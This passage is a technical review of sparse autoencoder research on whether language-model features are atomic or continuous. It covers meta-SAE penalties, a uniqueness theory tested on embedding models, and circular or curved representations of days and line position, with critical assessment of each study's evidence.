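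### Penalising decomposable latents

Bussmann and colleagues applied meta-SAEs to dictionaries of different sizes and found that larger ordinary SAEs were more decomposable, while Matryoshka SAEs were about equally decomposable at each size. The nested Matryoshka design makes latents less decomposable, although it does not directly optimize for this.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, made it an explicit goal of training. He trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalised the SAE for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE could reconstruct well. If **d** is a decoder direction and **d̂** is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, the penalty is

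p = exp(−‖**d** − **d̂**‖² / σ²)

σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as reconstruction error grows. When σ² is 1, a perfect reconstruction gives a penalty of 1, a squared error of 0.45 gives 0.64, and a squared error of 1 gives 0.37. The SAE's loss includes the average penalty over all latents, multiplied by a weight. Training alternates between ten steps for the SAE and five for the meta-SAE, which adapts to the SAE's new directions.

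During the SAE's steps, the reconstruction **d̂** stays fixed, so the penalty pushes each decoder direction away from it. The push is proportional to (**d** − **d̂**) times p, so a direction with an exact reconstruction gets no push. Reconstructions are rarely exact, but the push is still weakest on the latents that decompose best. The penalty also doesn't force the SAE to replace "red triangle" with "red" and "triangle", because moving the "red triangle" direction slightly to one side lowers the penalty too.

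Levinson tested the method on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents in the SAE and 1,800 in the meta-SAE. His main measure was the absolute value of the phi coefficient, averaged over all pairs of latents. The phi coefficient is the correlation between two latents being active. It is 1 if they are always active together and 0 if they are active together as often as chance predicts. He reasoned that latents with fewer shared parts should be less correlated. He tried nine combinations of penalty weight and σ². The best lowered the average by 7.5% compared with an ordinary SAE, from about 0.00227 to 0.00210, but raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's output raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

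The improvement is probably much smaller than 7.5%. Levinson also trained four more ordinary SAEs to see how much the correlation varies between runs, and it averaged about 0.00215. Compared with that average, the best setting lowered the correlation by about 2%, and the other eight settings didn't lower it at all. He says the effect grows steadily with the weight of the penalty, but at the highest of the three weights the correlation was 2.6% to 3.8% higher than for the first ordinary SAE.

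Levinson also used a test called fuzzing, which measures how well a written description of a latent helps a language model tell real examples of its activity from altered ones. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. The average rose from 0.230 to 0.248, a gain of 7.6%. When Levinson paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the ordinary SAE, the new latent scored higher in 51.6% of some 20,000 pairs, a small difference but one unlikely to be chance.

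In one of his examples, the ordinary SAE had a single latent for the word "too", while the new SAE had one for "too" meaning "excessively", as in "too hot", and another for "too" meaning "also", as in "me too". The descriptions of these narrower latents scored 0.68 and 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the single latent. In another example, a latent for "let" became three, for suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of subject ("Let me now turn to") and giving permission. Separating unrelated meanings of a word could help someone steer a model with one of them. But these latents are split by occasion, like the grammatical uses of "talk", and the examples don't show that any of the new directions can't be written as a sum.

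Levinson claims that the resulting latents are more atomic, but not that they are atomic. The most direct test would be to train a new meta-SAE on the finished decoder directions and compare how much variance it explains with the figure for an ordinary SAE, as Bussmann and colleagues did. Levinson doesn't report this. The penalty also depends on the size of the meta-SAE, and he tried only 1,800 meta-latents, so we don't know whether a larger meta-SAE would take the same latents apart.

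He repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 9B, a larger model from Google, using SAEs with 65,536 latents. The effects on correlation were small and mixed, and he treats the results as preliminary because training hadn't fully converged. The setting that had worked best on GPT-2 Large also raised the fuzzing score by 8.6%. In the ordinary SAE, one latent responded to both baked cookies and browser cookies. In the new SAE, baked cookies had their own latent, and browser cookies had two, one for web privacy in general and another that emphasised user tracking.

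## The case that atomic features exist

Levinson changed the training loss to make latents harder to decompose. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that special designs may not be needed, because ordinary SAEs approach a fixed list of atomic features as they grow, provided enough latents can be active at once. They turn the linear representation hypothesis into a precise postulate, prove consequences of it, and test them on two models.

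### The postulate

Write f(x) for the vector that a model computes for a text x. The postulate is that, for every x,

f(x) = Az(x)

A is a matrix with one unit-length column for each of M features, and z(x) lists the strengths of those features in x. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the features with strengths above zero might be tennis, Djokovic, Nadal, England and decisive victories. M can be much larger than the number of dimensions, but K has to be smaller than that number.

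Peng and colleagues also require that the strengths can be recovered from the vector, so two different lists with at most K non-zero strengths must never give the same vector, or nearly the same one. Formally, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed positive γ and every v with at most 2K non-zero entries, because the difference between two such lists can have that many. When K is 2 or more, A therefore cannot have "red", "triangle" and their exact combination "red triangle" all as atoms, because the same red triangle would have two descriptions.

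The main theorem also assumes that the inputs are varied enough for every set of K features to occur together somewhere, at strengths that don't all fit a few fixed ratios. Under these assumptions, any dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly must use at least K active entries on some input. Any exact dictionary with the same M and K is the same dictionary in a different order, and an exact dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K of them on some input. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, used AI to prove the final ones, and published verifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

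Suppose every activation vector lies along one of three directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.71, 0.71). A dictionary containing all three directions can represent any of these vectors with one entry. If we drop the third direction, the dictionary can still reproduce every vector, but those along the third direction need two entries. By this theorem, all three directions are atoms, even though the third is a weighted sum of the other two, because an atom here is an entry in the most efficient exact dictionary.

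The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes discussed earlier, because no object was both red and green and every property had a strength of 1. Under those conditions, nine latents for combinations could represent the objects with fewer active latents than six latents for individual colours and shapes. If some triangles had been only faintly red, a single "red triangle" direction could not have reproduced them all.

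### Why a small dictionary might still find atoms

Nobody knows M, the number of atoms, for a real model, and it is probably larger than any SAE's dictionary. Peng and colleagues therefore ask what a dictionary learns when it is too small. According to their "recovery principle", it learns the most common atoms, so a larger dictionary keeps these and adds rarer ones.

Choosing features is like choosing a vocabulary. Suppose you see a tree beside a sidewalk every day and may use only a few words to describe what you see. You could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, you would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". That vocabulary is no smaller than "tree" and "sidewalk", so if lone trees are common enough, the ordinary words are better.

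The argument only works if trees sometimes appear without sidewalks, so the theorem assumes that, for any two atoms, each is missing from at least a fixed share of the inputs that contain the other. It also assumes that the SAE may use K latents on every input. Using fewer then brings no benefit, which removes the incentive we saw earlier for combinations.

For a dictionary with m latents, the theorem applies to any atom whose frequency is at least C times the combined frequency of all atoms after the m most common, where C is a constant. One latent will point in nearly the same direction as that atom and be active on nearly the same inputs. If the *i*-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*², the number of atoms guaranteed a matching latent grows with the square root of m, so making the dictionary 100 times larger increases that number only tenfold.

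The size of C is a more serious limitation. C doesn't depend on m or M but does depend on K. For K = 32, the smallest value in the experiments below, the constants in the proof make C larger than 10³⁰⁰⁰, even if every other quantity is as favourable as possible. No atom could meet that condition in practice unless the dictionary already had room for all of them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak and the bound probably not tight. In simulations with 4,096 artificial atoms, eight of them active at a time, their SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees. The theorem is a reason to expect larger dictionaries to contain smaller ones, but we can't use it to estimate how much they will overlap.

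### General and specific features

Many pairs of real features break the rule that each must sometimes occur without the other. For example, the feature "is the word lion" never occurs without the feature "starts with L". Peng and colleagues prove another version of the theorem for families with one parent atom and two child atoms, in which the parent is always active together with exactly one child. For these families, a large enough SAE has a latent for each of the three atoms that is active on the same inputs as that atom.

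This version guarantees when the latents are active but not their directions, because several choices of direction work equally well. Suppose the parent direction **p** and the child direction **c** both have strength 1. We can write the activation as **p** + **c** or as 1.5**p** + (**c** − 0.5**p**), and both latents are active either way. We can also write it as 0**p** + (**c** + **p**), which is absorption because the parent latent is inactive.

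Peng and colleagues rule out absorption by assuming that a child feature can be stronger than its parent. If the parent has a strength of 0.5 and the child 1, and the child latent includes the whole parent direction, the parent latent would need a strength of −0.5, which an SAE can't represent. So the prediction that general latents survive in large SAEs depends on how strengths vary in real models, which they assume rather than measure.

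Peng and colleagues also describe how splitting should develop as a dictionary grows. For example, there might be atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog". If an SAE has only one latent for this family, that latent mixes all three directions and is active on both animals. With two latents, one represents "pet plus cat" and the other "pet plus dog", so no latent is active on all pets. With three, the SAE can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, and the general latent returns. Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions "molecules" and the temporary loss of the general latent "mesoscale feature splitting".

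Whether the general latent returns also depends on how strong the atoms are. If all three atoms always have a strength of 1, the two mixed latents already reconstruct everything with only one active at a time, so adding another latent doesn't help.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector so that a computer can search or compare texts. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. They set the number of active latents, *k*, to 32 for SAEs with up to 4,096 latents, 64 for those with 8,192 to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest.

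If larger SAEs keep the atoms that smaller ones found, many latents in a small SAE should have a counterpart in every larger one. Peng and colleagues paired latents one to one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their directions. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents had a match in all five larger SAEs. When they instead required a correlation of at least 0.7 between the latents' activity, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. In SAEs with between 16,384 and 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one between 80% and 92% of the time. This fits the idea that SAEs find common atoms first.

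SAEs trained on different texts should also share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of their data, and between 26% and 59% of the directions matched in each pair of SAEs. With principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, at most 15% of the directions matched, and the median was 1%.

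PCA is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because small changes in the data can rotate its directions. It also gave only 3,072 or 4,096 directions per mixture, compared with 16,384 latents, and eight of the ten pairs of mixtures shared some data. K-means clustering, which groups similar texts, would be a harder baseline. Peng and colleagues ran k-means on the same embeddings, but only to compare how common its clusters and the SAE latents were. The clusters all got smaller as their number grew, while larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as small ones and added narrow ones.

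To test the prediction about parents and children, they used three sets of labels: the first one or two letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each label, they chose the single latent that identified it best and tested it on held-out examples. The average F1 score at every level was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For cities, this result required embedding questions such as "what continent is [city] in", because no SAE could reliably detect the continent from the name alone.

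The letter "a" shows a general latent disappearing and returning. The table gives the share of words with each prefix on which the best "a" latent for the Gemini model was active:

| Latents | *k* | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At size 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general latent for most of the words. At size 131,072, the SAE had both a general latent and the specific ones. Peng and colleagues also searched this SAE for parent-child pairs of latents without using labels, and found 114,762. One chain runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

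### How strong the evidence is

The return of the general latent may have little to do with SAE size. The number of active latents also rose, from 32 to 128, and when Peng and colleagues used 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work on sparsity. The table is therefore not good evidence that a feature lost in a small SAE returns just because the SAE grows.

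The theory doesn't provide a way to find *K*, so *k* was set by a schedule. Raising *k* to 128 in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, to match the largest ones, lowered the share of persistent latents from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. A small dictionary may need fewer active latents because it contains only some of the atoms present in each text. But the theorem assumes the same *K* at every size, so it doesn't determine how quickly *k* should rise with dictionary size.

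The figure of about 70% is also the highest among the three sizes for which they report detailed controls. At size 512, 59.2% of Gemini latents persisted, and at 32,768 only 48.5% did, although there were just two larger SAEs to match at that size. The number of persistent latents grew with size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the recovery principle predicts.

Chance in training explains some of the missing matches. When two Gemini SAEs were trained from different random starts, 87.0% of the latents matched at size 4,096, but only 54.5% at 32,768. The unmatched latents at the larger size could be rare atoms that each run finds by luck, or arbitrary choices within a shared subspace, like the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found. We can't tell which from matching rates alone.

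Some of the unmatched latents in small SAEs may be molecules. One Gemini latent at size 4,096 responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. Peng and colleagues approximated its direction with a sum of 17 directions from the largest SAE, and this sum accounted for about 95% of its squared length. The largest terms in the sum included separate latents for the word, the films and the electrical devices.

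But a molecule can also pass the matching test. The latent for "ab" at size 2,048 was roughly 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction, so its similarity to the "ab" direction is about 0.85, well above the threshold. The 70% must include some latents that are not atoms under the theory.

The simulations show what we might expect if the theory were exactly right. When Peng and colleagues created the atoms and set *k* correctly, on average between 92% and 99% of latents persisted by activity, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. The real models at size 4,096 reached 60% and 66% with the easier threshold. Real embeddings differ from the postulate in some way, though it may only be that K is unknown and varies from text to text.

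It is also unclear how far the results extend to models that generate text. SAE researchers mostly study the residual stream, and Peng and colleagues call testing the theory there a natural next step.

Embedding models also make it hard to test whether an atom is a component of a mechanism. A test like mutual manipulability requires a system with further steps, and the vector is the model's final output, so no later layer uses it. We could remove the "jazz" direction and see which search results change, but this would tell us about the search system rather than how the model works. A unique sparse code shows that the vectors have only one efficient description. It doesn't show that the model computes with the entries of that description, and Peng and colleagues did not intervene on any latent.

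### Whether different models share atoms

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, a version of the work for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists a fourth prediction, that SAEs trained on different embedding models share features. Peng and colleagues discuss this as a stronger hypothesis, separate from their three predictions. That seems right, since the postulate is about one model at a time and would hold for each of two models even if they represented entirely different features.

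The evidence for shared features is mixed. Of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini SAE, about 11,000 (8%) had a counterpart in the Nemotron SAE with an activity correlation of at least 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gives 27,000 (21%). The number of matches rose with SAE size, but the share of latents that matched generally fell. The pairs include latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code, which are hard to explain as coincidence. But both models learned from human text, so similar latents could reflect the topics people write about rather than a common set of indivisible units.

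### Atoms defined by angles

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, claim to have found atoms in language models. By their definition, atoms reproduce the activations, only a few are active at a time, and they are nearly perpendicular to one another.

The last part raises the question of how to measure angles. We could stretch the space of a model's final vectors, much as we could rotate the residual stream, and adjust the last matrix to compensate. The output would stay the same, but the angles between directions would change. Hu and colleagues therefore introduce their own measure, the atomic inner product:

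⟨**u**, **v**⟩ = **u**ᵀS**v**, where S = (DDᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of D are the atoms. Since the atoms aren't known in advance, S is estimated from 100,000 activations in each layer. In effect, this rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction.

To support this choice, they compared the activations for 128 names of people and things. Measured by ordinary angles, even unrelated names pointed partly in the same direction. With the new measure, the typical angle was close to 90° in every model family they tried. But the rescaling would produce angles near 90° for almost any data. In a rescaled space with H dimensions, vectors have an average squared length of H, while the average inner product of two independently chosen vectors is at most 1. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the typical cosine must be close to zero whether or not the model has atoms.

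They judge candidate atoms by two criteria. Faithfulness, R², is the share of the variation in the activations that the atoms explain. Stability depends on the largest overlap between any two atoms, measured by their inner product. If no overlap reaches 1/(2K − 1), each activation has only one description that uses at most K atoms. This limit is 0.2 for three active atoms and about 0.013 for 40. Since a few pairs in a real dictionary may overlap more, they report q*, roughly the share of the dictionary for which the condition holds. Stability in this sense applies to a single dictionary and doesn't measure whether a second training run would find the same one.

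They measured both criteria in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 20,000 names from a collection of factual statements:

| Units | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Features from earlier methods | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Hu and colleagues' atoms | 99.9% | 99.85% |

They found their atoms with SAEs whose latents stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. They prove that a suitable threshold can separate the active atoms from interference if the weakest active atom is strong enough. With overlaps of 0.01 and ten active atoms, for example, the weakest needs at least 19% of the strength of the strongest. The theorem shows that such an SAE exists, but not that training will find it. They also state that the reconstruction is exact, but that would require zero interference. If two atoms overlap by 0.01 and both have strength 1, the encoder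 outputs 1.01 for each instead of 1.

The near-perfect scores may only reflect the dictionary storing individual examples. Hu and colleagues found that reconstruction was reliable only when the dictionary was large enough for the amount of data, in an experiment that varied both the number of examples and the number of latents in steps of 9,216. A dictionary with as many latents as examples could store each example as its own direction. It would then reconstruct every example with one active latent, and stability would also be perfect, because for K = 1 the overlap only has to be below 1.

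GPT-5.2 also rated the meanings of the atoms as clearer than those of neurons or earlier features. But a latent that stored one person's name would also have a clear meaning. A better test is whether the atoms reconstruct names that were not in the training data. If the number of atoms has to grow with the number of names, the dictionary may list the examples rather than the network's parts.

### How far this conflicts with meta-SAEs

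Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem is compatible with the meta-SAE results. The theorem allows a smaller dictionary whose descriptions are at least twice as long. The meta-SAE had far fewer entries than the SAE it decomposed, but needed about four entries for each latent, so a token with 40 active latents could need up to 160. The latent for Albert Einstein could be atomic in the sense that it belongs to the most efficient dictionary, and still fail Leask and colleagues' test because we can write its direction as a sum of meaningful parts.

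Another of their results makes such large savings surprising, though. For almost any choice of atomic directions, an exact sparse dictionary has to be more than half the size of the atomic one. The 2,304 meta-latents numbered less than 5% of the latents they replaced. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the meta-latents reproduced the directions only approximately. But they explained far more of the variance than they could have if the directions had been unrelated. Either atoms can be closely related to one another, or many of the latents were not atoms.

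In Peng and colleagues' molecular account, an SAE that allows too few active latents learns latents that each combine a general atom with a specific one. A meta-SAE should then find the general atom in many latents. They make a similar argument about the SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, where the directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and other San Francisco landmarks were close together. They attribute this clustering to too strong a sparsity penalty, and expect the directions to be farther apart in an SAE with enough active latents.

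Their own SAEs give some support for this. Among the latents for words starting with "a", the median similarity between directions was 0.144 at size 32,768 and 0.008 at size 131,072, where *k* was twice as high. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues decomposed had only about 40 active latents per token. But the one with 49,152 latents had 64 per dimension, more than the 43 in the largest Gemini SAE. If that GPT-2 SAE's latents were molecules, sparsity is a more likely cause than size.

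Peng and colleagues disagree with Leask and colleagues about which latents are the parts. Peng and colleagues write a small SAE's directions as sums of a large SAE's directions, while Leask and colleagues write a large SAE's directions as sums of directions much like a small SAE's. Both sums can be accurate, so we can't use accuracy to tell which SAE contains the parts. Training a meta-SAE on the 131,072 Gemini directions would be more informative. If those directions are atoms with no shared parts, the meta-SAE should reconstruct them little better than comparable random directions. Peng and colleagues don't report such a test.

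## Features that vary continuously

In the atomic theory, each feature has one direction, and only its strength varies. That suits a property like "mentions jazz", which a text can have to different degrees. It suits the days of the week less well, because they form a cycle. Researchers have found that language models store days, and some other ordered properties, as circles or curves. An SAE can cover a curve with a few latents or many, so latents may keep splitting even when the curve is a single feature.

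### When several dimensions make one feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allowed a feature to assign several numbers to an input instead of a single strength. But a feature with two numbers might just be two ordinary features side by side. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they fall into two groups, **a** and **b**, that meet either of these conditions:

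- The groups are independent, so that p(**a**, **b**) = p(**a**)p(**b**). An example is a feature for places whose coordinates are latitude and longitude.
- The feature is a mixture, which means that the inputs divide into two separate sets and **b** is always zero on one of them. An example is a feature for dog breeds with a separate direction for each breed.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition. Points spread evenly over a square are reducible, because knowing the horizontal position doesn't help us predict the vertical one. A circle is irreducible. If its radius is 1, a horizontal position of 0.6 means that the vertical one is 0.8 or −0.8, and rotating the circle doesn't remove this dependence. A straight line also meets the circle in at most two points, so no rotation and shift makes one coordinate zero on a sizeable share of inputs.

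Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. Their separability index is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

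Neither index is a good test of whether a circle is continuous. Seven equally common points spaced evenly around a circle are a mixture by the strict definition, since a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the inputs. With the band width that Engels and colleagues used, these points would have a mixture index of 29%, compared with about 22% for inputs spread evenly around the whole circle.

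### Days and months

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions. They expected the sparsity penalty to produce many latents with neighbouring directions rather than two that span a plane, because both of those would have to be active on most points. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two indices combined. Each group's reconstructions formed a circle in calendar order. The radius varied with the strength of the feature, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

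Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems like "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 like "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, although it also represents days and months in circles.

In the two larger models, they found the plane where the starting days or months lay on a circle. They replaced an activation's position in this plane with the position for another day, and set everything outside the plane to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a problem about the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral uses the angle to identify the day.

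At layer 8 of Mistral, a plane built from SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. It raised the model's score for the new answer above its score for the old one by an average of 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When both planes were used two layers earlier, the SAE plane still put the new answer ahead by 2.32, while the fitted plane left the two answers about level.

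These interventions show that later layers read the day from the plane, but not that the model adds days by turning the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Sheridan Feucht and others in which Llama reasoned about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition. The model also always answers with one of seven days, so we can't learn from these experiments whether positions between the days mean anything.

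In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Chris Olah suggested a test for continuous features. Any multi-dimensional feature can be treated as a collection of one-dimensional features, one for each ray from the origin. If the feature is continuous, there are infinitely many rays, and none has a special status. Finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence for such a feature. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral. The activation for the day moved towards the previous day on the circle in phrases like "very early on Monday", and towards the next day in phrases with "very late".

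### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose that a feature's activations fill a circle of radius 1 evenly, and an SAE may use one latent per input. It has *n* decoder directions, spaced evenly around the circle. For a point at an angle θ from the nearest direction, the best reconstruction is that direction multiplied by cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin²θ. The error is largest halfway between two directions, where θ is π/*n*:

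| Latents | Largest squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.146 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.0096 | 0.0032 |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter but never to zero, so splitting can continue indefinitely even though there is only one circle. By contrast, the splitting that the sparsity penalty caused among the coloured shapes stopped once every combination had a latent.

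If the SAE can use two latents per input, three directions 120° apart are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. Adding latents still lowers the L1 penalty, because a point halfway between two neighbouring directions needs a total activity of 1/cos(π/*n*), which is 2 for three latents, 1.08 for eight and 1.02 for sixteen. When λ is 0.1, going from eight latents to sixteen lowers the penalty at such a point by only 0.006.

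In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on a circle, an example of a feature manifold (a curve or surface of activations that represents one property). The loss kept falling slightly as the latents covered narrower arcs, and the circle could take dozens of latents before the loss levelled off.

They worried that common manifolds could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. In their model, the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*^(1+α), and the loss on a feature with *n* latents is proportional to 1/*n*^β. The SAE divides its *N* latents among the features to minimise the total loss. If β is greater than α, the number of features that receive a latent grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller than α, that number grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)),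 because the common manifolds take a growing share of the latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, doubling the dictionary adds only 62% more features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. A circle is unlikely to cause the problem, because with one latent per input its error falls as 1/*n*² (β = 2). The slow gains came from surfaces with more dimensions. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, and the higher-dimensional spheres could take at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off.

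But when the points also varied in their distance from the origin, as they do when a feature varies in strength, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a ReLU latent is active when its input passes a threshold. The threshold selects an arc if all the points are equally far from the origin, but if their distances vary, a point near the origin in the latent's own direction can give the same input as a distant point well off to the side. Michaud and colleagues report this early levelling off for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which both use thresholds. A TopK SAE keeps the largest latents, and their order doesn't depend on the distance from the origin, so it might keep splitting the feature among more latents.

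Their estimate of α also needs correcting. They measured how quickly the frequencies of latents fall off in two Gemma Scope SAEs, found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, and inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives the slope as −(1+α), so these slopes make α negative, and then the problem wouldn't arise for any β. As they point out, though, the frequencies of latents may differ from those of features.

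They also looked for direct signs of crowding, since latents that cover one small manifold should have nearly identical directions. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, few latents had a close neighbour. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97 cosine similarity, but in the one they examined, those neighbours were never active.

### Finding the latents that belong together

If a manifold is the real unit, we need a way to find the latents that cover it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and the whole group is active for every point on the manifold. In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the manifold, and almost none are active together. In dilution, which lies between the two, many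 latents overlap and no small group is enough to represent the manifold.

One study trained SAEs of five designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and examined manifolds for properties such as days, colours, temperatures and years. None of the designs achieved capture. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade.

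To find such groups without knowing the property in advance, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if latent *i* is active on an input and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability:

p(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* is active overall, and *J*ᵢⱼ accounts for the direct connection between latents *i* and *j*. *J* is positive for latents that span a manifold together and strongly negative for latents that cover different parts of it, because when one is active the other usually isn't. A large *J* of either sign therefore suggests that two latents belong to the same manifold.

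Bhalla and colleagues compared this method with four others on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure of how often latents are active together separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not, which makes sense because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. The test was small, but the method also found a family of latents that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

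Bhalla and colleagues conclude that interpretability research should treat geometric objects as its basic units. They say this would also help explain why training runs give different results, as in the earlier example of activations spread over a plane. They regard grouping latents after training as a workaround, because latents that serve several purposes make the groups less distinct.

### Position in a line

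The best-studied example of a curve comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, the model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found ten latents for this count in a dictionary of 10 million. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. The ranges widened at higher counts.

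They also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten latents reproduced this curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Replacing the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The model also has a curve for line width, similar to the one for the count. Certain attention heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the heads respond when the line is nearly full. This wouldn't work if the model stored the count along a single direction, because a one-dimensional quantity can't be rotated. We can also describe this step as a table of interactions between latents. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid but say the latents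 impose a "complexity tax" because they break one operation into many pieces.

Dictionaries of different sizes covered the curve with latents of very similar ranges, so the endless splitting in the circle calculation did not occur here. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line gives the latents a fixed place to begin. They did find some splitting of another kind, in which three latents covered roughly the same range, from 20 to 45 characters, but one was active mainly in texts with long lines and another mainly near the end of the line.

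### One curve or many similar features

If the basic unit of explanation is the whole curve, that unit is larger than a single latent. Dividing the curve among ten or a hundred latents would give a finer description, but the attention heads that rotate the curve act on all of it at once. On another view, "one continuous feature" and "many similar discrete features" describe the same thing, because computers store activations with limited precision, so every feature has a finite number of possible values, and enough similar directions can approximate any curve.

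We can draw a smooth curve through any finite set of points, so we can't tell from the shape alone which reading is right. But the two readings predict different things between the points. If the curve is continuous, inputs with intermediate values of the property should produce activations there, and moving an activation there should have an intermediate effect on what the model does.

Gupta and colleagues tested both predictions on the days of the week, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moved activations along it in equal steps at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Tiny changes at layer 2 also had the least effect on layer 28 in seven regions, one around each day. Moving activations around the ring at layer 28 had a smoother effect, which may explain why an earlier study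 that intervened at a late layer found gradual changes.

They then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps:

- In sentences like "It was 3 pm on Monday", the clock time moved the day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as much. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.
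- In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation didn't move around the ring towards the other day. It moved inwards, and when the two days were equally likely, its distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller. This is how a one-dimensional feature behaves when its strength falls.
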